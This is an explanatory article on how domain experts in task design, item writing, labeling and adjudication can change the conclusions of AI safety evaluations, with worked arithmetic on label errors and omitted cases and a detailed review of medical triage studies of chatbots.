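# When Domain Experts Change the Conclusions of AI Safety Evaluations: Task Design, Item Writing, Labeling and Adjudication

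## The four stages of building an evaluation, and what counts as changing its conclusion

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause harm, and how much. It is built around a dataset of test cases, called items, along with the correct answers or scoring rules. Developers run the model on the items, score its answers and draw a safety conclusion from the scores, such as that model A is safer than model B or that a model falls below the risk level at which its maker has promised extra safeguards. Companies, regulators and hospitals act on these conclusions in medicine, law and biosecurity, the field that works to prevent the release of dangerous organisms.

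Some of the people who build these datasets are domain experts, with professional training in the field being tested, such as physicians, lawyers and virologists. Others are crowdworkers, who lack that training and earn a small fee for each task. Language models also do a growing part of the work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standardized tests for language models) and found handwritten items in 43.3% of them and model-generated items in 31.2%. Expert time is expensive, so a team needs to know where using it would change the result.

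Building a dataset involves four kinds of work: task design, item writing, labeling and adjudication. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) instead divides a benchmark's whole lifecycle into five phases (design, construction, evaluation, analysis and public release), but nearly everything that a crowdworker or a physician might do falls into the construction phase.

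### One item from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people with headaches.

Task design means deciding what harm or ability to measure, in what situations, and in what form the model must answer. A team without a physician might well choose exam questions, each with a full case description and four possible diagnoses. A physician would probably object that people with a dangerous headache are harmed by delays in care, and that they seldom know which symptoms matter. She would want to use incomplete messages like those patients write, and to score whether the chatbot sends the person to care in time.

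Her objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues describe benchmarking as a series of steps in which researchers turn a phenomenon into a task, score the task with a metric, and use the score to support a claim about the phenomenon. The exam fails at the first step, since a model can name the disease and still fail to get a worried patient to a hospital. A second concern is coverage, or how fully the items represent the situations in which harm can occur. Psychologists treat this as part of content validity. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

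The second stage is item writing, which means composing the items and, for open-ended answers, a rubric, or written list of scoring criteria. A crowdworker might write, "I'm 72 and I've had a bad headache for three days. What should I do?" A physician might add that the patient's scalp hurts during hair brushing and their jaw aches when chewing. At that age, the combination suggests giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness unless doctors treat it quickly. The added symptoms let the item test whether the model recognizes a specific danger.

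Labeling means either assigning the reference label (the answer that counts as correct) or rating the answers that models give. For the physician's version, the label should be same-day care. A crowdworker who does not recognize the pattern may label it "see a doctor this week", and a chatbot that tells the woman to wait will then get full marks.

Adjudication settles disputes over labels. Suppose one physician labels an item "emergency department now" and another labels it "urgent appointment within 24 hours". The team can have them talk it over, call in a rheumatologist, take a majority vote of three, accept both answers or drop the item. A majority vote can let two generalists overrule the one doctor who has seen the disease, and routinely dropping disputed items removes the hard cases from the dataset.

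Many teams use late expert review, bringing experts in only at the end to check, correct or delete items that others have written and labeled. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about the foundations of early literacy, automates the reading of source documents, the drafting of questions and the first quality checks, and reserves experts for the final review to save their time. *VIALS* (2026), a test of interpreting visual material from the life sciences, uses experts from the start. One expert writes each task and its answer, and a second (often a third as well) then answers it without seeing the first answer, taking 16 minutes on average. The task is kept only if the answers agree or the experts reach consensus in a follow-up review. The two designs were not compared on the same material, so these examples don't show which works better. But the headache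 item suggests how late review could fail. A late reviewer who reads "72, bad headache for three days" beside the label "see a doctor this week" may reasonably approve it, because the item doesn't mention the patient's aching jaw.

### A score, a ranking or a decision

Expert input nearly always changes something, but much of what it changes doesn't matter. Suppose a hospital will accept a chatbot only if it gives dangerous advice on at most 5% of items, and will buy the safer one if two pass. The table shows invented results for two chatbots with the original dataset and with three possible outcomes of expert input.

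| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 2% | 3% | Buys A |
| The scores move | 3% | 4% | Buys A |
| The ranking changes | 4% | 3% | Buys B |
| A score crosses the threshold | 6% | 7% | Buys neither |

In the second row, the experts made the measurement more accurate but did not change the hospital's purchasing decision. The hospital has a reason to act differently only if the ranking changes or a score crosses a threshold.

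Published corrections of benchmarks show both patterns, though mostly outside safety testing. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) reports that stricter tests for the coding benchmark HumanEval lowered scores by as much as 19.3 to 28.9% but barely changed the order of the models. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which covers image recognition, accepting corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points, but the old and new rankings were close, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90 (1 means an identical order).

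In other cases, correcting the labels changed the ranking. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and their colleagues (2026) corrected a random sample of 100 examples from a popular benchmark for systems that turn plain questions into database queries, then reran 16 systems. Some systems moved by as many as nine places, and one, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. *RePOPE* (2025) relabeled a test of whether models see objects that are not in a picture, and some of the top models fell to the bottom on the main metric. Label errors that hurt every model equally don't affect the ranking, but the ranking can change when errors favor a habit particular to some models, such as readily answering "yes".

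Task design can also make an evaluation's conclusion wrong, even when every label is correct. In a materials-science example from *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026), the benchmark measured one property (formation energy), but the practical decision depended on another (the band gap). In all 50 test splits, choosing by benchmark score selected a different model than choosing by behavior on the actual decision.

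Thresholds matter most for the largest risks. Several AI companies have published frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous capability. Experts have to interpret the wording of these thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes an OpenAI threshold for cyberattacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and someone with security training has to decide which targets those are. The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), if releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. With L at 100 and even odds beforehand, the paper calculates that a developer needs at least 915 tests if the harm rate is one in a hundred,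 and 92,097 if it is one in ten thousand. An expert who persuades a team that the harm is rarer than it assumed can therefore make an adequate evaluation inadequate before labeling begins.

### Isolating one stage

To find out whether experts matter at a given stage, researchers should change who does that stage, hold the other stages fixed, and compare the conclusions. For labeling, physicians and crowdworkers would label the same items, which would give the same models' answers two sets of scores. Item writing is a little harder to test because new items need new labels, so the same group of labelers has to label both sets of items under the same instructions.

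Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, made this kind of comparison but varied a prompt instead of a person. Six models each gave one answer to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public safety test. An LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) then graded those same answers under 12 prompts that were worded differently but shared one definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but models in the middle often swapped. The swing was 39.6 points for requests about copyright but only 4.3 for chemical and biological requests, where the stakes are highest.

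Two lessons carry over to experiments with people. Rewording an instruction without changing its structure or framing moved one model's rate by up to 20.1 points, so a study that compares one team of experts with one team of crowdworkers needs a second team of each kind to show how much similar teams differ. Zhang also could not say which of the 12 prompts was right, because the study had no human labels to compare them with. Similarly, a difference between two groups of people shows that the choice of group matters, but deciding which group to believe requires an outside standard.

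In practice, corrections seldom involve only one stage. The experts in Jin and Zhu's study fixed faulty questions and answers, so the new ranking reflects changes to both item writing and labeling.

### Measuring agreement

When researchers have no outside standard, they usually report inter-rater reliability, which measures how much independent raters agree on the same items. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, as "safe" usually is in safety testing.

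Take two physicians who each read 100 chatbot answers and mark 90 safe and 10 unsafe. They agree on 88 answers: 84 that both call safe and 4 that both call unsafe. If each had handed out the same marks at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

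The low kappa is consistent with the physicians' labels, since each flagged ten answers as dangerous but they had only four in common. If each had marked half the answers safe and half unsafe, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

Krippendorff's alpha is based on a similar idea. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with ordered scales, where a 1 against a 5 should count as a larger disagreement than a 4 against a 5 (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). For the two physicians, alpha is 0.34.

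For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from error. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They also point out that the average of several raters' scores generally has a higher ICC than a single rater's scores, so a reader needs to know which of the two a study reports.

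Careful raters can still get a low coefficient. In a medical checklist study, *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but their kappa was 0.027 because nearly all the answers were the same. In a guide to kappa for medical researchers, McHugh writes that its correction for chance agreement assumes a good deal of guessing, which trained raters may not do, and recommends reporting the plain percentage alongside kappa.

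High agreement doesn't show that raters are right, since they can share a mistake. LLM judges are cheap and fast, but a judge can give highly repeatable scores that track human ratings poorly, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three senior law students and three LLM judges rate the same pieces of legal reasoning. On how thorough the reasoning was, the judges agreed with one another far more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), yet each judge correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The correlations may be weak partly because the students' scores bunched near the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate with. The students and the judges did rank the three tested prompts in the same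 order.

Newer judges can do better. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's ratings of 72 research ideas correlated with those of three experts at 0.59, about as closely as the experts' ratings correlated with one another (0.57). The judge fell short of the experts' agreement with one another when rating the ideas' soundness, which is probably the quality closest to what a safety grader has to assess. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found them unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from the one they already applied. A physician's careful definition of harm may therefore have little effect on the scores, even if it is included in the judge's prompt.

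### Medicine, law and biosecurity

The three domains differ in what can serve as the outside standard.

Medicine offers the most evidence for checking experts' judgments. Guidelines specify how quickly a patient with suspected giant cell arteritis needs treatment, and a biopsy or the patient's eyesight may later show which expert was right. McHugh notes that raters will hardly differ on whether patients with sepsis survived, but will differ on how red the skin around a wound is. Rating a chatbot's answer for potential harm is usually more like judging redness.

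In law, the reference label can come from a court's ruling instead of an outcome, and the ruling binds the parties whether or not other lawyers agree. Raina and colleagues used one case about restricting printed material sent to a prisoner in Turkey. A lower court held the restriction unlawful, the Turkish Constitutional Court overturned that finding, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the restriction had a legal basis. Fully trained judges had therefore given opposite answers to the same question. An authoritative label also does not guarantee construct validity. The European court found a violation in 77% of the cases in the study, so a program that always answered "violation" would have matched the model's accuracy under two of the three prompts.

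Biosecurity evaluators can seldom check their labels against the harm they are trying to predict, because the attacks have not happened. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support any numerical threshold. Experts therefore tend to supply the standard themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) set its limit for finding faults in biological laboratory protocols at 41.3%, the average error rate of human experts on two tests. The average error rate of leading models was already close to that limit, so a somewhat different panel of experts could have changed the verdict. The nearest substitute for observing harm is measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other sources of information. This requires trials with human participants, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)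 reports that evaluations with representative numbers of participants remain uncommon.

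## What measurement theory says late review can and cannot repair

Long before language models existed, educational testers had to show that a test score justified the decisions a college or an employer based on it. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two main threats to that justification. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test leaves out part of what matters. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, in which the scores also depend on something unrelated to the ability being tested. Messick held that both are present in every assessment.

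Irrelevant variance can make scores too low or too high. Difficult prose in a science test lowers the scores of poor readers, while unintended clues in the wording raise the scores of some test takers. Experts can introduce such clues. If the physician in the headache example writes "jaw claudication", the textbook term, instead of "my jaw aches when I chew", a chatbot may recognize the phrase and pass an item it would fail with a real patient.

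Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treated getting from a score to an action as a chain of inferences. In Kane's example, a college uses an algebra test to decide which students start calculus and which take a remedial course first. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra, that the cutoff is in the right place and that the remedial course works. The argument is only as strong as its weakest assumption, so Kane advised testers to examine the most doubtful one instead of collecting more support for a safe one.

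A later guide for medical educators, *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, lists Kane's inferences as scoring, generalization (from the score to performance across the test setting), extrapolation (to the real world) and implications (for the decision). Under scoring, another primer, *Validation of educational assessments*, places the wording of items and the training of raters. It places the sampling of items under generalization. Applied to the four stages of building a dataset, the two threats look roughly like this:

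| Stage | What the team may leave out | What irrelevant influence it may let in | What a late reviewer can fix by correcting or deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task design | A whole class of harms or users | An answer format that gives clues | Very little |
| Item writing | Variants within a class, such as vaguely described symptoms | Clues, ambiguity, needlessly hard wording | Flawed items, but not missing ones |
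| Labeling | Usually nothing | Wrong reference labels, lenient or harsh ratings | Nearly everything, if the reviewer finds the errors |
| Adjudication | Hard cases, if the team drops disputed items | The shared mistakes of a majority | Bad rulings, and dropped items if the team kept them |

Deleting bad items can change a ranking. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared 10 language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without the items that appeared to have writing errors. Some models moved two places, a larger shift than random deletion of the same number of items produced. But each deletion narrows the test, so a reviewer who removes irrelevant variance this way may add to the underrepresentation.

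### How wrong labels distort a score

Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, *e* the share of items with wrong reference labels, and *w* the probability that the model's answer matches a wrong label. On a correctly labeled item the model gets credit when it is right. On a mislabeled item it gets credit only when it makes the labeler's mistake. If the model is equally accurate on both kinds of item, then

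measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + we

With a = 0.90, e = 0.27 and w = 0.05, the result is 0.657 + 0.0135, or about 67%. The 27% is realistic. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) judged at least 27% of one medical test's labels to be wrong or impossible to compute, and found that the original labels understated leading models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points.

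Whether this kind of error is cautious or dangerous depends on what the test measures. If the items test whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice, wrong labels make it look worse than it is, and a hospital may turn down a safe product. If they test whether a model can help make a weapon, a high score is a warning sign, so the same errors make the model look safer than it is. At e = 0.27, a model that answers every item correctly scores only 73%, which would not reach a developer's warning threshold of 75%.

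Correcting every wrong label brings *e* to zero and restores the true accuracy. This is the best case for late expert review.

### When wrong labels reverse a ranking

For two models, A and B, subtracting one formula from the other gives

A's measured lead = (1 − e)(a_A − a_B) + e(w_A − w_B)

If both models match wrong labels equally often, the second term is zero, so A's lead shrinks but A stays ahead. B can overtake A only if it matches wrong labels more often than A does, by a margin greater than A's true lead multiplied by (1 − e)/e. With 27% wrong labels, that factor is 2.7. Suppose A is 90% accurate and B 88%, and they match wrong labels 5% and 12% of the time. A then scores 67.1% and B 67.5%, so the less accurate model ranks first. With 3.3% wrong labels, the factor is 29, and a two-point lead is almost impossible to overturn.

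*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that a classifier with the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest possible accuracy on clean ones, under two conditions. The chance of each labeling mistake must depend only on an item's true category, and within every category the right label must be more common than any particular wrong one. This is reassuring when choosing among nearly perfect models, but it doesn't settle which of two models is better when both fall well short of the maximum. It also doesn't cover labelers who make more mistakes on hard cases than on easy ones, as labelers in medicine probably do.

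Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets. Five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged image or text that was checked. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the test sets. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged, much as the formula would predict for so few errors. On the mislabeled photographs alone, correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

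Part of that reversal is automatic, since a model that matches a wrong label cannot also be right. The selection of photographs may also have helped the ResNets, because the algorithm relied on predictions from a ResNet-50 and the subset contains only photographs for which crowdworkers accepted the algorithm's replacement label. Still, the result shows how much models can differ in *w*. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of such photographs rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

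With more label errors, the ranking of two models can reverse on the whole test. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, trained and tested two image classifiers on labels of which 40% were wrong. The first scored 46.5% and the second 45.9%, so a developer would have deployed the first. On clean labels, the first scored 65.8% and the second 69.9%. If each classifier was equally accurate on the well-labeled and the mislabeled images, the formula implies that the first matched wrong labels about 18% of the time and the second about 10%. The first had evidently learned more of the errors in its training labels, which were the same kind as those in the test. A language model could gain the same advantage by training on data from the crowdworkers or the older model that labeled the test.

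Differences in *w* can be much larger than that. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that one leading reward model (a model that scores other models' answers, often during training) agreed with detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. A gap that large would cancel a lead of about 15 points on the correctly labeled items if 27% of all labels were wrong, and a lead of 1.4 points if 3.3% were wrong.

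Other conclusions can change even when the ranking of models is stable. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, corrections barely changed the order of the models but reversed a result about robustness, measured as how a group of 22 models performed on a hard test relative to what their ordinary accuracy predicted. The group went from 3.7 points below the prediction to 2.1 points above it, but stayed below it on the half of the images that a person had corrected.

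### Cases that the test leaves out

Omissions follow different arithmetic. Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of the cases that a test covers and on 40% of a class that the test omits, perhaps patients who describe their symptoms vaguely. The omitted class makes up 30% of real cases. The true failure rate is

0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 40% = 15.5%

but the test shows 5%. If the hospital's limit is 10%, it accepts a chatbot that it should reject. Every label in the test may already be correct, in which case the most careful relabeling leaves the score at 5%. With these failure rates, the conclusion is wrong whenever the omitted class makes up more than one real case in seven.

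The ranking can also be wrong. Suppose a second chatbot fails on 8% of covered cases and 10% of omitted ones, giving it a true failure rate of 8.6%. Only the second chatbot meets the limit, but the hospital would prefer the first.

High agreement among the labelers can't reveal missing items, because they rate only the items they are given. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, notes that a benchmark can yield the same score every time while systematically under-covering its subject. It is hard to know how often this happens, but narrow scope is common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks that their designers had defined in advance. A fixed list of risks may not omit much, but someone who knows the field has to judge what is missing. Messick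 noted that testers have traditionally relied on expert judgment for this.

### Do the earliest stages matter most?

If reviewers can only correct and delete, they cannot repair omissions made in task design, so experts should spend their time there to prevent them. This reasoning does not extend to every kind of mistake, because the hardest mistakes to repair are not necessarily the most damaging, and Kane's weakest link can occur at any stage of the evaluation.

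The database-query benchmarks that Jin and Zhu audited are a good counterexample. Their questions covered a useful range, but experts found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one benchmark and 62.8% in the other. In one case, the annotators had treated "K-12" enrollment as enrollment in grades 1 through 12, leaving out kindergarten. The experts corrected a sample of 100 examples, keeping the same databases and broadly the same tasks. The original leaderboard ranking on that sample closely matched the ranking on the full set (a correlation of 0.85), but it only weakly matched the ranking on the same examples after correction (0.32).

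These benchmarks had already been through late review. For BIRD, two annotators worked independently and an expert then checked the result. For Spider 2.0, reviewers corrected 45% of examples in one round of validation and 5% in the next, which must have made the dataset look nearly clean. Northcutt and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with ImageNet. Their expert reviewers judged 16% of a random sample of photographs that the algorithm had not flagged to be mislabeled. Because the algorithm had left 89% of all photographs unflagged, the true error rate was probably close to 20%, instead of the 6% first reported. Late review that covers only flagged items can therefore miss most of the errors.

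Evidence from safety testing also suggests that scoring can matter more than the choice of items. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) scored 13 models' answers to the prompts of five safety benchmarks, using all five benchmarks' scoring methods on each set of answers. Changing the scoring method moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. One benchmark's method rated 97% of the answers to that benchmark's prompts unsafe, while another method rated 12% of the same answers unsafe. Models tuned for medicine or finance were among those whose ranks varied most. Meditron3, a medical model, moved across six positions.

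Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small. The scoring method had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models. The comparison also provides little evidence about omissions, because all five benchmarks take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. If those policies omit a harm, all five benchmarks probably omit it too. The stages were also not independent. Scoring methods agreed most on prompts that the designers had chosen for having specific answers, and least on prompts that a toxicity filter had selected. Better item writing may therefore reduce the damage from poor scoring.

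The case for early involvement is weaker still if late reviewers may add items. Suppose the hospital's test has 1,000 items and reviewers add 50 from the missing class. The chatbot fails on 20 of those and 50 of the originals, for a combined rate of 6.7%, which is still under the limit. The reviewers would have to add about 429 items to match the real mix of cases. They could add fewer if they scored the two classes separately and weighted each by how common it is. From the 50 added items, they can estimate that the failure rate in the missing class is between 28% and 54%, and even the lower figure implies an overall rate of about 12%.

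Weighting requires knowing how common each kind of case is. Yu and colleagues propose estimating this from records of real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones, a roughly twofold difference. Weighting each rate by how often that type of request appears in a collection of real conversations widened the difference to about sixfold. Hospitals could make similar estimates from their own patient messages, but evaluators of biological threats have no record of attacks to use.

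Reviewers who can't add items can instead narrow the claim, a remedy Kane described. The hospital could accept the chatbot only for the kinds of cases the test covered, provided it can reliably send other patients elsewhere.

Both remedies depend on someone noticing the gap, and expertise may not be enough for that. *Fault Trees* (1978) reports an experiment in which people judged diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. Some diagrams lacked whole branches, and experienced mechanics and college students alike were quite insensitive to what was missing. A physician reading 1,000 finished items may also miss gaps. She would probably find more of them by listing the dangerous situations she knows before she opens the dataset, then checking which have no items.

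## Experiments that change the task while keeping the clinical content

The effect of task design is hard to isolate because a new task usually comes with new items and labels. The best evidence comes from medicine, where several teams have kept the patients' symptoms the same while changing the wording of the message, the form of the answer or the definition of harm. Much of this evidence concerns one test of ChatGPT Health, a tool for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

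### Where the 51.6% comes from

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how well the tool tells people how urgently they need care (triage). Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers submitted each of these 60 case descriptions in 16 variants, producing 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance.

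Three physicians on the research team independently labeled each vignette, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The urgency levels were A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) and D (go to the emergency room now). For half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted two neighboring levels. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 0.90. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to give a short explanation, one letter and a confidence rating. It had to use only the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

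The tool under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the label required. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, announced in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the tool had under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. According to the British medical magazine Pulse, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

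The 51.6% is 33 misses in 64 responses, and the tool chose C in all 33. The responses cover only four vignettes, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The supplementary tables by Ramaswamy and colleagues show 13 misses in 16 responses for asthma with measurements, 15 in 16 for asthma with symptoms only, 5 in 16 for ketoacidosis with measurements, and none for ketoacidosis with symptoms only.

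Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. If the physicians had accepted either C or D for the asthma patient, as they did for suspected appendicitis, the rate among the remaining emergencies would have been 5 in 32, or 16%. The choice of emergencies mattered as much. After a reviewer objected that there were only four emergency vignettes, the researchers tested 128 prompts about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and ChatGPT Health got all of them right. Pooling the two sets gives 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%.

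Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the two sets apart because they think the tool recognizes textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is progressing. The results fit that explanation, but the support comes from only two illnesses, and mostly from one. The study ran 16 variants of each vignette, but as the same reviewer pointed out, the variations had little effect on triage, so the 64 responses are closer to four independent observations than to 64.

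A second finding from the study changed when the researchers wrote more vignettes. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variants with symptoms only, and in none when the message also included normal laboratory results, which suggested that irrelevant test results stopped the banner from appearing. After a reviewer asked for more vignettes, the researchers expanded the test to seven scenarios, each with and without measurements. The banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes, and in one scenario it appeared more often with the measurements (16 of 16 responses) than without them (7 of 16). The researchers concluded that the safeguard was unpredictable. That probably needs a different fix than a safeguard that fails whenever test results are included.

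### The same patients in four formats

The reviewer had also suggested letting the tool answer freely and then converting its answers to the four levels. The researchers replied that the fixed format made scoring reproducible and that they had not tested other prompts. They listed forcing the tool to answer with a letter as a limitation. They also argued that 51.6% was probably a lower bound on real-world error, because real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than the vignettes do.

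Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the format matters in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In their first study, they gave five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a physician's direction. The models chose the right triage level 63.6% of the time with exam-style instructions copied from the original test, and 70.1% of the time with patient-style messages and free-text answers, which two LLM judges converted to answer letters.

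The researchers then varied only the answer format for a single asthma case, running each model 25 times per format. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it all 25 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

The second study tested six models on the 60 original vignettes. It used one of the 16 variants, in which nobody plays down the symptoms and the patient faces no obstacle to care. The researchers presented each vignette in its original wording and rewritten in a patient's voice with the same facts, and collected both letter and free-text answers.

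| Wording | Form of answer | Right level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, but the under-triage rate for emergencies varied threefold. If a hospital accepted at most 25% under-triage on these four vignettes, the six models as a group would pass in both letter formats and fail in both free-text formats.

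The most accurate model changed too. Claude Opus 4.6 led with the original prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the original wording and free text, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the patient's voice and a letter. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash tied for first with the patient's voice and free text. Much of this change could be chance, because no model led by more than about four points and each vignette accounts for 1.7 points.

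The content of the answers explains much of the 50%. Every miss in that format was a C. For ketoacidosis with symptoms only, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so they often recorded a C. When the same message ended with a request for one letter, the models chose D in all 12 trials.

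The scale has no letter for same-day care, so the correct answer to the headache example from the first section would fit neither C nor D. Physicians chose these response options but left this gap, which a physician might have been expected to notice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also searched the free-text answers to the rewritten messages for keywords. By this rough count, 60% of the answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% asked at least one question. A real patient could reply, but all four formats ended after the model's first answer.

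### Why the two studies disagree

Free text raised accuracy by 6.4 points in the first study, but in the second, free-text answers to the rewritten messages scored 3.1 points below answers to the original prompts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues offer three reasons for the difference. Some of the patient-style messages in the first study left out measurements, while the second study kept every fact. The first study also removed both the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message) and the answer format, so it could not separate their effects. Finally, the judges had to reduce a detailed answer to one letter, which may have lost information.

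The third reason is incomplete, because LLM judges scored the free-text answers in both studies. Judging errors could have distorted the results more in the second study, where the two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to the rewritten messages, compared with about 5% in the first.

The choice of cases probably matters more. In the first study's asthma case, free text led every model to recommend emergency care. In the original symptoms-only asthma vignette, the six models chose emergency care (D) in 4 of 12 trials with the original prompt, and in none when the prompt used the patient's voice and allowed free-text answers. The effect of free text can therefore reverse between two descriptions of the same disease, so no fixed correction for the answer format would work. The researchers withdrew their earlier version's general claim that natural interaction fixes the models' triage.

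The effect also varies by model. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, used the same 60 cases to study three smaller models whose internal activity they could inspect. With patient-style messages, free text raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 16.7 points and lowered that of Gemma 3 12B by 10.0. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity as they processed the case could tell emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats. The signal was weaker when the model selected its answer letter. The models probably had the information they needed in either format, and the format affected how they turned it into an answer.

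### What the clinicians caught

The rewritten vignettes provide a small test of late expert review. A language model wrote them under rules that forbade adding or removing facts. A physician with experience in emergency departments and remote triage, who had not seen any model's answers, then compared all 60 with the originals. The rewriting had changed the content or the urgency of eight, and the researchers replaced them. Four of the eight had weaker signs of urgency than the originals, which could have made the models appear to under-triage. Another was the ketoacidosis vignette with laboratory results, one of only four vignettes used to calculate the emergency rate.

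Late review suited this job well because the physician could compare each rewrite with its original. The physician also found faults in the originals, such as patients who quote laboratory reference ranges and illnesses that present in unusual ways. The researchers left these faults in place to keep the replication faithful.

To audit the two LLM judges, a physician labeled 24 model answers without seeing the judges' labels. The sample deliberately included many hard cases, and the judges agreed with each other on only 13. Among the 23 answers available for comparison, the physician's label matched at least one judge on 14 and both judges on 4.

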